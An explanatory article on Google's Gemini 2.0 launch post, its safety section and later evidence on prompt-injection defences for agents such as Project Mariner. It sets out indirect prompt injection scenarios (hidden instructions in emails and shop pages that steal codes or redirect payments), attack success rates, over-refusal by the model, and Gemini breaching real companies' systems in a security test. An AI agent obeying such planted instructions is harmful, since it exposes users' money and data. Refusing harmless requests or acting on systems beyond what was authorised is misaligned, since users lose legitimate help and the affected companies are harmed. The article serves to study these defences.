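# Google's Gemini 2.0 Launch Post and Its Section "Building Responsibly in the Agentic Era" (December 2024)

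## What did Google announce on 11 December 2024?

On 11 December 2024, a year after the first Gemini, Google announced Gemini 2.0. Gemini is the family of AI models that Google DeepMind, the company's research laboratory, builds for Google's chatbot, search engine and developer services. Google presented Gemini 2.0 as the basis for AI agents, which are AI systems that answer users and also take actions for them, such as clicking, typing or calling software tools.

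Google announced Gemini 2.0 in a two-part blog post, *Introducing Gemini 2.0* (2024). It opens with a note from Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company, Alphabet. Demis Hassabis and Koray Kavukcuoglu, then chief executive and chief technology officer of Google DeepMind, wrote the longer main text on behalf of the Gemini team. Most of that text is about products, but its second-to-last section, "Building responsibly in the agentic era", covers safety in about 350 words, roughly a sixth of the page. The section lists an internal review committee, automated safety testing, work on image and audio risks, privacy controls for one prototype and training against hidden instructions for another. Google's shorter launch summary, *Gemini 2.0*, has one sentence on safety, which mentions a gradual approach and trusted testers.

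### The model and who could use it

Google released one model that day, Gemini 2.0 Flash. Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu wrote that it beat Gemini 1.5 Pro, a bigger model of the previous generation, on key benchmarks and at twice the speed. It accepted text, images, video and audio, and could produce text, pictures and speech. *Gemini 2.0 Flash (Dec 2024)*, from the research group Epoch AI, ranks it second by capability among the 94 models tracked at its release. It now ranks 147th of 253.

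Google called the release "experimental", its label for a model the public can use before it reaches general availability, the stage at which Google offers it as a finished product. Access was wide. Any developer could send requests to the model through the Gemini API, the interface that connects outside software to Google's models, and get text back, but only early-access partners could generate speech and images. Users of the Gemini app around the world could choose a chat version from a menu. Google promised general availability for January, but the Gemini API release notes list the date as 5 February 2025 (Google, 2026), so the model was in public use under the experimental label for eight weeks.

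Google also gave subscribers to its paid Gemini Advanced plan Deep Research, a feature that explores a topic and compiles a report. It had also begun limited tests of Gemini 2.0 in AI Overviews, the AI-written answers in its search engine. Pichai said AI Overviews reached a billion people.

The three agents in the post had a much smaller audience. Project Astra and the browser agent Project Mariner went to trusted testers, and Jules, a coding agent, was an early experiment. Google described its whole approach as "exploratory and gradual". That is fair for these prototypes but fits the model less well, because the features a developer needs to build an agent (function calling, code execution and search) were open to every developer on the first day.

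### What Google meant by "agentic"

Pichai defined agentic models as models that understand more of the user's surroundings and can "think multiple steps ahead, and take action on your behalf, with your supervision". Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu listed the technical capabilities such models rely on.

The most important capability is tool use. A developer gives the model a description of a function, such as one that looks up train times. When a request requires the function, the model produces a structured instruction with the function's name and the details it needs. The developer's software runs the function and returns the result to the model. In compositional function calling, the model chains several such calls, for example using the train times to create a calendar entry. For websites with no such function, the model has to work from the screen. It takes in the pixels along with the page's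 text, code, images and forms, and produces clicks and keystrokes. Planning means breaking a request into steps. A long context keeps the earlier steps and their results available to the model, and speed matters because an agent may need a new model response at every step.

Supervision is the most important part of Pichai's definition for safety. Suppose a tenant receives a forged email saying that an £84 gas bill is due on Friday. If the tenant asks a chatbot about the bill, the chatbot repeats the false information, but the tenant still has to open the bank's website and decide whether to pay. If the tenant asks an agent to deal with the bill, the agent opens the email, follows the link, enters the card number and pays. The forger might also have used white text on a white background to tell any AI system reading the email to send the money to a different account. The tenant doesn't see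 that text, but the model receives it with the rest of the email.

In this attack, called indirect prompt injection, instructions hidden in content the model reads, such as an email or web page, make it act against the user's wishes. Chatbots are also vulnerable, but they output text, and a person usually has to act on that text before any money is spent. An agent can spend money without a person's involvement unless its designers require approval, as Google did when it had Mariner ask for confirmation before a purchase.

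Developers look for such weaknesses by red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail or misbehave. They usually report the results in a model card, a short public document on a model's make-up, intended uses, limitations and safety results. Google published the card for Gemini 2.0 Flash four months after the launch.

### Astra, Mariner and Jules

Google had first shown Project Astra, a prototype of a "universal" assistant, at its developer conference in the spring of 2024. It was a phone app that took in live video and sound and talked with the user about them. The December version could converse in several languages or a mixture of them, and could use Google Search, Maps and the image-search tool Lens. It replied at about the pace of human conversation. It could remember up to 10 minutes of the current session and recall more of a user's past conversations than before.

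*Google deepmind project astra mariner ai agent* (2024), a report carried by TechYes, describes how a journalist from The Verge saw that memory at work on Google's campus in Mountain View. In a hidden room, three televisions displayed famous artworks by Munch, Seurat and Hokusai. When a Google product manager asked which one to talk about, Astra replied that the Seurat had already come up and suggested Munch's *The Scream*. Memory makes the assistant more useful but also increases the amount of private information it could leak, since a camera that records a painting will also record a bank letter on the table. Google's safety text on Astra begins with the risk that users will accidentally share sensitive information.

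Project Mariner, new in December 2024, was an experimental extension to Google's Chrome browser that did tasks on websites for the user. According to Android Authority's *Google quietly kills Project Mariner as the AI agent race shifts gears* (2026), Mariner worked in a loop, taking frequent screenshots of the browser, picking out the buttons and text, then clicking or typing. Typical uses were filling in forms, looking through job listings and booking travel.

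The only performance figure Google gave for its agents was Mariner's score of 83.5% on WebVoyager, a benchmark of complete tasks on real websites. Google called this state of the art, but it means Mariner failed about one task in six, a high rate for anything that involves a payment. Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu acknowledged that Mariner was "not always accurate and slow to complete tasks today" and predicted rapid improvement. The score measures only competence on ordinary websites. It does not show how the agent behaves on a page built to deceive it, so it does not support the post's later claims about prompt injection.

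Jules worked inside GitHub, where many programmers store and discuss their code. A developer could give it an issue (a logged bug or request), and Jules would draw up a plan and carry it out "under a developer's direction and supervision". DeepLearning.AI's account of the launch, *Multimodal Modeling on the Double*, adds that Jules handled Python and JavaScript and that Google planned to make it generally available in early 2025. Google also mentioned agents that advise players during video games, which it was testing with the studio Supercell, and early experiments with robots.

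### Launch-week coverage

The first reviewers wrote about what the model could do. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes a blog on language models, tested it on launch day and described the results in *Gemini 2.0 Flash* (Willison, 2024). He had it describe a crowded photograph of pelicans and draw boxes around the birds. The live audio and video connection impressed him most, and he called it "straight out of science fiction". He mentioned Astra and Mariner only briefly because he cared more about what people could already use.

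One of these experiments touches on safety, though Willison did not present it that way. When asked to write and run code that fetches a web page, the model tried one Python library, then a second, and stopped after a few more failed attempts. The attempts failed because Google had cut off the code environment from the network. The restriction worked even though the model had no information about it, because a limit in the software around a model does not depend on the model's good behaviour.

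Abner Li's article for the news site 9to5Google, *Google announces Gemini 2.0 with agentic focus, coming to Gemini app*, summarised the features and release dates. Li explained that by agents Google means systems that use reasoning, planning and memory to get something done for the user, but he did not mention Pichai's condition about supervision. The Verge was less enthusiastic about the prototypes. Its article, which TechYes carries as *Google smart glasses ai gemini* (2024), placed Astra somewhere between a "neat concept video" and an "early prototype", though it acknowledged that Astra was the most ambitious version of Google's AI work. DeepLearning.AI covered the race with OpenAI, noting that Google had launched one day before ChatGPT gained live video.

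In their launch-day articles, neither Willison nor Li discussed the responsibility section or mentioned that Google had released the model without a model card. Two articles are a small sample. Still, the omissions are easy to understand, because both writers had a new model to write about and a missing document is hard to notice on the first day.

### What became of the products

Google has since retired or begun to retire most of what it announced. It closed Project Mariner on 4 May 2026, according to APH Networks' *Google Closes Project Mariner, Web Browsing AI Shut Down Earlier This Week* (2026), which quotes PC Mag's report that there was no prior warning. Google wrote on the project's web page that its technology had "voyaged to other Google products". Roth (2026), in *Google shuts down Project Mariner*, names two of them, AI Mode in Google Search and Gemini Agent, which takes on multi-step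 tasks for users. Android Authority adds the Gemini API. It attributes the closure partly to the cost and slowness of an agent that processes a stream of screenshots, and partly to the rise of rival agents that edit files and write code.

Google therefore continued to offer browser control by a model after the prototype ended. It had previewed a "computer use" model for developers in October 2025, and in June 2026 it added the tool to Gemini 3.5 Flash for browsers, phones and desktop computers. Google advertised prompt injection detection as a feature of the June version.

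Gemini 2.0 Flash is no longer available through the Gemini API. Google scheduled the experimental version to close on 9 December 2025 and shut down the finished version on 1 June 2026. Google never published the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it independently, so outside researchers who want to check the post's claims now have little chance of running new tests. They have to rely on measurements made while the model was in service.

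By contrast, Google DeepMind's undated page *Project Astra* still describes Astra as a research prototype, and Google has been moving Astra's abilities into other products. In a 2025 statement quoted in Engadget's *Project Astra, Google's vision for a universal AI assistant*, Hassabis said that the Gemini app would start to become a universal assistant with video understanding, screen sharing and memory. Screen sharing and video understanding have since reached Gemini Live, the app's spoken mode. According to Android Central's *What is Project Astra?*, some of the project's staff are now in the Gemini app's organisation, while others are still building prototypes at Google DeepMind.

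Jules took longer to arrive than planned. Google's *Changelog* (2025) dates its public opening to 19 May 2025 and the end of its beta phase to 6 August. By then, supervision worked differently from how the launch post suggests. Jules worked by itself on a separate virtual machine, where it installed software, changed the code and ran the tests. The developer could choose to follow its progress, and Jules submitted the result for the developer to review.

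On 29 October 2026 Google announced that it would shut down Jules. It is moving the agent's abilities into Antigravity, the agent-based programming platform it launched in November 2025, Europa Press reported in *Google anuncia el cierre de su agente de codificación Jules* (2026). Antigravity is to run remote tasks autonomously in the background. Hale (2026), in *Google kills off Jules, its AI coding agent*, puts the product's lifespan at less than two years. A user of a Taiwanese developer forum, ryanvale (2026), gives the fullest timetable in *Jules 要收攤，Git 裡的程式碼還不夠讓 agent 接手*: developers could finish open sessions until 11 November, after which Jules became read-only, and the service ends on 31 December 2026.

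## What safeguards did the responsibility section describe, and how do they work?

The responsibility section of the launch post by Pichai, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu first describes Google's general method: research on several prototypes, repeated rounds of safety training, work with trusted testers and outside experts, and risk assessments. It then gives five examples in bullet points. Some describe finished work and others describe plans or research, and the verbs are the best way to tell them apart.

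| Bullet | Done | Under way | Still exploring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal review | "we've worked with" the review committee to identify risks | | |
| AI-assisted red teaming | Gemini 2.0's reasoning has "enabled major advancements" | Using the results to make the model safer | |
| Image and audio safety | | "we'll continue to evaluate and train" | |
| Project Astra | "we've already built in" controls for deleting sessions | | "we're exploring" protection against accidental sharing; "continuing to research" unintended actions |
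| Project Mariner | | "we're working to ensure" that the model puts the user's instructions first | |

Google gave no figures in any of the five.

### The review body

In the first bullet, Google wrote that it had worked with its Responsibility and Safety Committee (RSC) to "identify and understand potential risks", which is an advisory role. Google did not say in the post whether the RSC could stop a launch.

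The *Gemini 2.0 Flash Model Card* (2025), which Google published four months later, describes a larger role for the RSC. During development, the RSC reviewed the first ethics and safety assessments of the model's new capabilities and gave feedback. Later it reviewed the results of assurance evaluations, in which Google staff outside the development team test the model, and "made release decisions". These evaluators keep their test prompts secret from the developers and share only general findings, because training the model on the test questions would make good scores unreliable.

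A week after the model card, Google (2025) described the same process in a report to the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, but wrote that RSC decisions "inform releases". If the RSC only informs release decisions rather than making them, it can be overruled when it wants to block a model. The model card is better evidence for Gemini 2.0 Flash because it is about that model, whereas the OECD report covers Google's practice in general. Even so, Google did not specify in the card whether the RSC approved the experimental release in December, the finished version in February or both.

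Google also varies the group's name, using "Committee" in the launch post but "Council" in the model card, in the OECD report and on Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* page. These are almost certainly the same body, since Google calls it a "longstanding internal review group" in the post and on that page. Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief operating officer, and Helen King, its vice president for responsibility, co-chair the group. It checks research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI Principles, the company's published rules for its AI work. A separate AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, deals with extreme risks from more powerful future systems.

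Both chairs are company executives, and outsiders cannot check the RSC's work because Google has not published the committee's minutes, its criteria for approving a release or any case in which it refused one. Teams may fix problems before the RSC meets, or the RSC may rarely object.

The RSC may no longer have the final say on models. Google's *Progress Report* (February 2026) identifies Google DeepMind's "Launch Review forum" as the body that approves model releases. Google then planned to move a responsibility team of about 90 people from Google DeepMind to global affairs in September 2026, closer to the company's lobbying and public policy work. The plan caused concern inside the company that the team would become less independent and less able to identify risks in new models, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026).

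### AI-assisted red teaming

Human red teamers can write only a limited number of hostile prompts, so Google also uses models to write them. Google claimed in the second bullet that Gemini 2.0 had extended this from detecting risks to "automatically generating evaluations and training data to mitigate them".

Google did not publish the full procedure, but Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) lists the main components. Google trains AI agents to find weaknesses in other AI systems, has models write test sets from experts' examples, and uses "autoraters", which are models that grade other models' answers. A loop built from these components would work roughly as follows, taking a rule against helping with bank fraud as the example:

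1. An expert writes a few test prompts, such as a request for an email in which a bank asks customers for their passwords.
2. A model turns them into hundreds of variants. Some ask for the email in Portuguese, and others ask for it as a scene in a play.
3. The model under test answers all of them.
4. An autorater compares each answer with the rule. Suppose it finds that the model refused the plain request but wrote the email for the play.
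5. The play prompt joins an evaluation that developers will run on later versions. Similar prompts, each with a better answer attached, become training data.
6. The developers retrain the model and run the loop again, and the attacking model looks for whatever still works.

This method can miss failures because the models may share blind spots. If the attacker, the target and the autorater all belong to the Gemini family, they were probably trained on much of the same data. Suppose fraudsters have a slang term for stolen card numbers that none of the three models can interpret. The attacker won't use it deliberately. If the term turns up by chance, the target treats the request as innocent and the autorater passes the answer. The measured failure rate can then fall with every round while the blind spot remains.

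The loop can also make a model too cautious. An overly strict autorater fills the training data with refusals, and the model learns to turn down harmless requests. In the model card, Google listed over-refusal as one of the main safety limitations of Gemini 2.0 Flash and gave "Do I sound Italian?" as an example of a question it might refuse. Google did not say whether automated red teaming contributed to this.

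Google kept using human testers, the obvious remedy for shared blind spots. Its Content Adversarial Red Team, a group of human specialists, had run more than 150 exercises across Google's products by February 2025 and completed over 350 in 2025 alone. Google also pays outside researchers who report vulnerabilities. However, it did not publish in the post or the model card how many of Gemini 2.0's failures the automated loop found and how many only people found. People outside Google would need those numbers to judge the size of the "major advancements".

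### Image and audio safety

In the third bullet, Google promised to continue existing work, reasoning that a model that handles images and sound can produce more complex outputs.

The number of cases to test grows quickly as a model handles more kinds of input and output. A text-only chatbot has one combination to test, text input with text output. Gemini 2.0 Flash accepts four kinds of input, alone or in any mixture, which makes 2⁴ − 1 = 15 possible inputs. Even if testers consider only one of its three kinds of output at a time, they have 15 × 3 = 45 combinations of input and output, and they still have to vary the topic and language for each.

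Testers can't assume that a model that behaves safely with one kind of input or output will do so with others. A model that refuses a typed request might comply when the same words appear in a photograph of a handwritten note. Inputs that are harmless separately can also be harmful together. For example, a stalker could submit a photograph of a stranger at a bus stop and ask, "Where does she work?" Speech brings its own risks, such as imitation of a real person's voice.

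Google's main practical safeguard was the early-access restriction on speech and image generation, which it later described as part of a phased release through trusted testers and in selected countries. The restriction applied only to outputs, and every developer could send the model images from the first day. In the model card, Google later reported a small rise in policy violations on questions about images compared with Gemini 1.5 Pro.

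Google also requires applications that generate pictures or sound to include a tool such as SynthID, its watermark for AI-generated content. A watermark can help people identify a fake, but it doesn't stop anyone from making one.

### Project Astra: deletion and prevention

For Astra, Google had already built privacy controls that "make it easy for users to delete sessions", but it was still "exploring potential mitigations" for users who share sensitive information by accident.

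A preventive safeguard acts before Astra processes private information, while deletion acts afterwards. Suppose a user moves a phone around the kitchen and asks Astra where the keys are, and the camera also captures a bank letter on the table. A preventive safeguard could blur the letter before the video leaves the phone. Deletion helps only if the user realises that the letter was in view, and by then Astra has already processed the image and may have used details from it in a search. Google did not explain in the post whether deleting a session also removes what Astra remembers from it in later conversations.

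Anyone else in the kitchen has even less protection. A visitor did not start the session, may not know about it and cannot delete it, and the user may see no reason to delete it. Google's bullet covered only what users share, not what bystanders reveal. Bystanders are a bigger concern with the prototype glasses that Google was about to give a small group of testers, because people are less likely to notice a camera in a pair of glasses than a raised phone.

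In its 2025 progress report, Google cited its research on "contextual integrity", the principle that an assistant should share only information that suits the situation. For example, it should include a user's nut allergy in a restaurant booking, but not their bank balance. An assistant that followed this principle would keep the contents of the bank letter out of the booking, though the camera would still have recorded the letter.

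The Astra bullet ends with a broader promise that Google was "continuing to research" how to make agents reliable sources of information and keep them from taking "unintended actions on your behalf", but it names no specific safeguard. An agent can take such actions without an attacker's involvement if it misreads a request or mistakes one website for another. By February 2026 Google had built a simulated online environment where it could test agents without risking harm to the public web. According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), Google confirmed in September 2026 that Gemini had entered three real companies' systems during a security test after mistaking them for authorised targets, but Google did not consider this misalignment (a fault in the model's own aims).

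### Project Mariner: the active tab and the final confirmation

The fifth bullet is about indirect prompt injection. Google said it was "working to ensure" that the model learns to put the user's instructions above those of third parties, so the training was unfinished. In the next sentence, however, Google described this work as already having a result, writing that it "prevents users from being exposed to fraud and phishing attempts".

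Earlier in the post, when introducing Mariner, Google also described two limits that were already in place. The agent could type, scroll or click only in the browser's active tab, and it asked the user for final confirmation before "certain sensitive actions", such as a purchase.

People Matters reported that Kavukcuoglu justified the tab limit by saying users should know exactly what the agent was doing for them. But the limit meant they had to watch Mariner and could not use the computer for anything else while it worked. Mariner also avoided accepting cookies or agreeing to terms of service.

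A shopping task shows what the two limits can and cannot stop. Suppose a user asks Mariner to buy running shoes for under £80 and has their email open in a second tab. A page on the shop's website contains hidden instructions for AI agents to copy the latest security code from the user's email. The tab limit stops Mariner from clicking or typing in the email tab. But Google did not mention a limit on which websites Mariner can visit, so the instructions could direct it to open the email site in the tab it is already using, where the user is probably still logged in. The user's best chance of stopping this is to watch Mariner as it works.

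The hidden text might instead tell Mariner to enter the user's phone number in a public product review, which the agent can do without leaving the active tab. Mariner would ask for confirmation first only if Google counted posting a review as a sensitive action, and the only example Google gave was a purchase.

Mariner then reaches the checkout with shoes for £79 and a £30 membership that the shop added by default, and it has to ask the user to confirm the order. A user who reads the order will notice the membership and refuse, but one who has approved 20 earlier orders without trouble may click without reading, in which case the confirmation gives no protection. Even careful reading won't help if the shop is fake and never sends the shoes, because the order looks exactly like what the user requested. Google could have made Mariner ask more often, but users would probably have read each request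 less carefully.

Google later gave Mariner's users more ways to supervise it. Google's *How to use Project Mariner* explains that they could watch a task live, take it over or replay it. A replay can reveal a mistaken purchase, but only after the agent has made it. Replays also created a privacy risk, because anyone with the link to a shared task could see every step except those the user had taken over.

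Google has since added stronger limits to auto browse, a newer feature that does web tasks in Chrome. According to Google's 2026 report, the agent can interact only with data related to its task, which should make it harder for the agent to stray into the user's email. A second model checks the agent's proposed actions and blocks any that do not fit what the user wants.

The list of sensitive actions is also longer. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* says that the agent "aims to ask" for confirmation before it submits a web form or sends a message, which should cover the phone number in the review. The agent may also ask the user to take over the last step of a payment. That makes it harder to approve a purchase without thinking, although a user who trusts the fake shop will still pay the £79. Google warns that these safeguards do not guarantee protection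 against all risks.

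## Did Gemini learn to ignore hidden instructions?

In the launch post's bullet on Mariner, Pichai, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu write that Google was training the model to resist hidden instructions, and make the stronger claim that this "prevents" exposure to fraud and phishing. Perhaps Google only meant that the training would do so once complete. But the sentence is in the present tense, and someone deciding whether to let an agent read their email would assume that the protection already worked.

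Five months later, Google's own researchers published results that make the strong claim hard to defend.

### Why the problem is hard

A language model receives trusted instructions and untrusted data as one stream of text. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise their latest emails. The software around the model combines the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, the user's request and the text of the emails into one input. The model then writes a summary or calls a tool, such as the one that sends email. If one of the emails contains an instruction to send the user's passport number to a stranger, the model receives that instruction in the same form as the user's request.

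Database programmers solved a similar problem long ago. They send the command and the customer's details to the database separately, so the database never runs a customer's name as a command, whatever the name contains. Language models have no such separation. A developer can label the emails as untrusted, but the labels are also text, and the model has to learn to follow them. Training can make this much more likely but cannot guarantee it.

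Users often want an agent to follow instructions in an email, so developers can't solve the problem by training the model to disregard them all. If a landlord emails a form to fill in and the tenant asks the agent to deal with it, the agent has to do what the landlord wrote. An identical email from a fraudster would be an attack. The model has to judge what the user wanted and whether the sender has any right to make the request, often from very little information.

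### Google DeepMind's test

Google DeepMind measured the problem in Shi and colleagues' *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). The researchers gave Gemini simulated email and calendar tools and fictional private data to protect. They then used automated attacks to try to make the model leak the data, and scored each attack on 500 test cases per scenario that they had not used to develop that attack.

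The held-back cases matter because a real attacker usually can't see the user's conversation with the agent. Google explained in *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems*, an earlier account of its testing, that an injection therefore has to work across many conversations to achieve a high success rate. Google also made its attacks as strong as possible, reasoning that weak ones reveal little about how vulnerable a system is.

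The first target was a version of Gemini 2.0 with no defences against injection. In every setting, at least one attack succeeded in more than 70% of cases and cost less than $10. An attacker could easily recover that cost, since they could email the same injection to thousands of people and it would work in most conversations.

These results show how Gemini 2.0 behaved without protection, and therefore how much Google's training needed to improve its resistance to hidden instructions. They don't directly refute a claim about a model that was being trained to resist such instructions.

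### What training achieved

For Gemini 2.5, the next generation, Google DeepMind used adversarial fine-tuning, which is extra training on examples of attacks. Its automated system generated injections that worked against Gemini, and the researchers placed them in realistic scenarios. They paired each scenario with the correct response to the user's original request. In the email case, that would be an ordinary summary, with no message to the stranger. After this training, the model was more likely to ignore the injection and carry on with the task.

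According to Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025), the training did not significantly reduce performance on normal tasks. A low attack success rate alone would prove little, because a model that refused to read any email would also resist every attack hidden in an email.

Gemini 2.5 resisted the attacks much better than Gemini 2.0. Across the six results that Shi and colleagues reported for each model, the attacks' mean success rate fell from 89.4% against Gemini 2.0 to 42.1% against Gemini 2.5. SecurityWeek highlighted an automated attack called TAP, which succeeded in 99.8% of email cases against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% against Gemini 2.5.

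The researchers called this a 47% reduction, but the mean success rate fell by 47.3 percentage points, from a starting rate of 89.4%. That is a relative reduction of about 53%, so the paper's wording slightly understates the improvement. This is real progress on the modest claim in the launch post, though the attacks still worked in about two cases out of five.

### Attacks that adapt

Google DeepMind also tried simpler defences that require no retraining. Some change the model's input:

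- In-context learning adds examples of injections and of the right way to respond to them.
- Spotlighting marks the untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart from the user's request.
- Paraphrasing rewrites the untrusted text, which can break an attack that depends on exact wording.

Other defences try to detect attacks. A classifier predicts whether a text contains an injection, and a perplexity filter flags text to which a language model assigns a low probability, such as some machine-generated attacks. In self-reflection, the model reviews its own behaviour for signs of manipulation.

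These defences looked promising until the researchers used adaptive attacks, which they tailored to each defence. Spotlighting and self-reflection were much less effective against these attacks. Google DeepMind concluded that a defence tested only against fixed attacks gives "a false sense of security".

Unchanged and adaptive attacks can give very different results. In the paper, the success rate of attacks that the researchers reused unchanged fell from 92% to 18%, while an adaptive attack still succeeded in 94.6% of calendar cases. A developer who tested only unchanged attacks would conclude that the problem was mostly under control. But a criminal who keeps changing an email until it works is much closer to an adaptive attack, so the adaptive results are better evidence on whether Gemini "prevents" fraud.

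Adding a warning to the model's instructions took little effort and helped a great deal. With the warning, attacks in one test succeeded only 6.2% of the time. But the warning is just more text in the same input as the attack, and an attacker who knows about it can look for a way around it.

### What the test leaves open about Mariner

Shi and colleagues tested the core model with simulated tools, not Mariner or any other browser agent, and they left out the further guardrails in Google's deployed products. Their results therefore can't show how often an attack on one of Mariner's trusted testers would have succeeded. The risk could have been lower because Mariner asked for confirmation before purchases, or higher because a browser agent reads pages that anyone can write.

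Google has not disclosed whether the model inside Mariner was specially trained to resist injection. Google DeepMind's list of published cards, *Model cards*, has no entry for Mariner, though it has one for the Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model of October 2025.

Mariner's model may therefore have resisted injection much better than the version in the paper. But Google would have needed a defence in December 2024 that outperformed the one it presented as an advance in May 2025, and it has never mentioned one. In May, Google DeepMind wrote that "no model is completely immune", even after the new training. That is very hard to reconcile with the word "prevents" in the launch post.

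### From a resistant model to a restricted agent

Google DeepMind's answer was defence in depth, which uses several layers of protection so that an attack has to get past all of them. Google had already written that it did not expect a "single silver bullet defense" against injection.

Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks* describes the layers of defense the company added around Gemini 2.5 in the Gemini app and Workspace, its office software. In the email case, a classifier would look for malicious instructions in the emails. If it missed one and the model obeyed, the software could remove a suspicious link from the answer before the user clicked on it. The user might also have to confirm a risky action, and might see a notice that Google had blocked an attack.

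Layered defenses can stop more attacks than the model alone. For example, if 42% of attacks got past the model, a classifier missed 10% of attacks, and the two failed independently, 4.2% (0.42 × 0.10) would get past both. But an adaptive attacker looks for injections that both miss, so the true figure could be much higher.

Researchers also keep finding new weaknesses in the products around the model. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gemini Trifecta Highlights Dangers of Indirect Prompt Injection* reports that the security company Tenable found three vulnerabilities in Gemini products. One of them let attackers plant instructions in the log entries that a Google Cloud assistant summarises. Google now says it defends Workspace continuously, with staff and outside researchers searching for new kinds of attack and the company updating its protections in response.

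In a 2025 paper on secure agents, Google's security engineers argued for a more general approach, in which agents have clearly identified human controllers, limited powers, and actions and plans that people can observe. They also wanted to combine the judgement of AI models with fixed rules in ordinary software. A fixed rule works regardless of what the model does, as in Willison's launch-day experiment.

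Google applied this approach to Chrome's agent in December 2025, a year after the launch post. The design uses the same protections as auto browse: a second model that vets proposed actions, limits on what the agent may access, and user confirmations. The second model receives a description of each action but not the web page's raw content, so text hidden on the page can't reach it directly. The limits apply to whole websites and separate those the agent may only read from those where it may click and type.

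Suppose a user asks the agent to compare hotel prices, and a hotel review contains a hidden instruction to open the user's online bank. The main model may follow it, but the site limit should still block the action because the bank has nothing to do with hotel prices. The vetting model can also reject the action.

Attacks that resemble the user's task are harder to stop. If the user asks the agent to book a room and a hidden instruction promotes a particular hotel, the agent still books a room on an approved site, so the vetting model is unlikely to flag the action. The user might notice the odd choice at the confirmation step, but only if they know the alternatives.

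Mariner's tab limit and confirmations were early versions of two of these protections. In the launch post, Google based its claim about fraud on what the model would learn. The main change in the Chrome design is that Google assumes the model will sometimes obey an attacker and tries to limit the damage.

### What outsiders measured

Google DeepMind called Gemini 2.5 its "most secure model family to date", a comparison with its own earlier models. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst in an independent test of 13 leading models, a three-week public contest held by the AI security company Gray Swan. In the contest, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on the models. The 41 scenarios included email assistants, shopping bots, coding agents and agents that operate a computer. Gray Swan's *Your AI agent can be compromised. You'd never know* reports that 8.5% of attacks on Gemini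 2.5 Pro succeeded, compared with 0.5% for the most robust model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

Gray Swan's 8.5% rate and the 42.1% in Google DeepMind's paper measure different things. Gray Swan counted every attempt, including people's early failures, whereas Google DeepMind scored attacks that its software had already refined. Gray Swan also counted an attack as successful only if the agent did something harmful and hid it from the user, which is harder than causing the harm alone.

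The contest's concealment rule is especially relevant to the launch post because Google relied on users to supervise its agents. A user who sees only a normal-looking final answer has no reason to intervene. Attackers can also try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 1 − 0.915¹⁰, or about 59%. Attackers can reuse strategies too, since some of those in the contest worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on models from several families.

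The latest independent results are much better for Google. *FrontierBreach*, by the security firm PromptArmor, tested 22 models on long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. The firm added attacks based on real ones it had seen, with goals that included stealing data and installing ransomware. Google made the two most resistant models.

| Model | Attack success rate | Margin of error (95% confidence) |
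|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 points |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 7.6% | ±3.8 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 10.0% | ±4.2 points |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 22.4% | ±5.9 points |

The margins of error for the top three overlap, so their order is uncertain. The gap between Gemini 3.6 Flash and the two Gemini 4 models is too large to be chance. Google published the cards for 3.6 Flash and Argon less than three months apart, in July and October 2026. Better training against injection may explain the gap, but PromptArmor's test can't separate the effect of training from the effects of other differences between the models. Newer models don't always resist attacks better. Attacks succeeded in 31.4% of cases against Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, and in 50.0% against its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro.

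These figures can't be compared directly with Google DeepMind's 42.1% for Gemini 2.5, because the tasks and attacks were different. They aren't estimates of everyday risk either, because PromptArmor designed its attacks to succeed against the best models. About one in 40 of its attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon worked, and PromptArmor says it knows of no other benchmark that has recorded a success against that model.

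## What safety documentation did Gemini 2.0 have, and how did people respond?

The launch post gave no safety results for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Google published the model card on 15 April 2025, 125 days after the launch and 69 days after general availability.

| Date | Event | Days since launch |
|---|---|---|
| 11 December 2024 | Experimental release | 0 |
| 30 January 2025 | Stable version reaches the Gemini app | 50 |
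| 5 February 2025 | General availability for developers | 56 |
| 15 April 2025 | Model card | 125 |
| 20 May 2025 | Paper on prompt injection | 160 |

Google dropped the experimental label in two steps. On 30 January, it began releasing the stable version to Gemini app users, including free users, according to 9to5Google (2025) and Android Authority's *Gemini 2.0 Flash is finally ready for prime time* (2025). On 5 February, it opened an updated version to developers for use in finished products, according to the date on Google's developer blog.

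Google (2025) included two short paragraphs on safety in its main announcement that day. Google had trained the 2.0 models with a method in which Gemini criticised its own answers, and was using automated red teaming to look for risks, including indirect prompt injection. The announcement gave no results for either and did not mention a model card. Yet in a progress report the same month, Google (2025) wrote that "we regularly publish external model cards and technical reports".

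### What the six pages contain

Most of the card is about what the model can do. The safety results fill one table of five scores, all from automated tests and all expressed as changes from Gemini 1.5 Pro:

| Test | Change from Gemini 1.5 Pro | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Text safety | −1.0 point | Fewer violations |
| Safety in several languages | −1.0 point | Fewer violations |
| Safety of text answers about images | +1.5 points | More violations |
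| Tone of refusals | +1.5 points | Better tone |
| Following instructions safely | No change | |

Without the starting rate, a reader can't tell how much these changes matter. A one-point fall could mean that violations halved, from 2% to 1%, or that they hardly changed, from 20% to 19%. Google wrote that violation rates on images "remained low" but did not say what it counts as low. The card does give actual scores for capabilities, such as 90.9% for 2.0 Flash and 86.5% for 1.5 Pro on a set of hard maths problems.

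Google named over-refusal and a tone that could still seem "preachy" as main safety limitations. It also listed its safeguards, from filtering the training data to filtering the product's output, but gave no figures for how much any of them helped. Google had mentioned work with "external experts" in the launch post, but it didn't mention any outside testers in the card.

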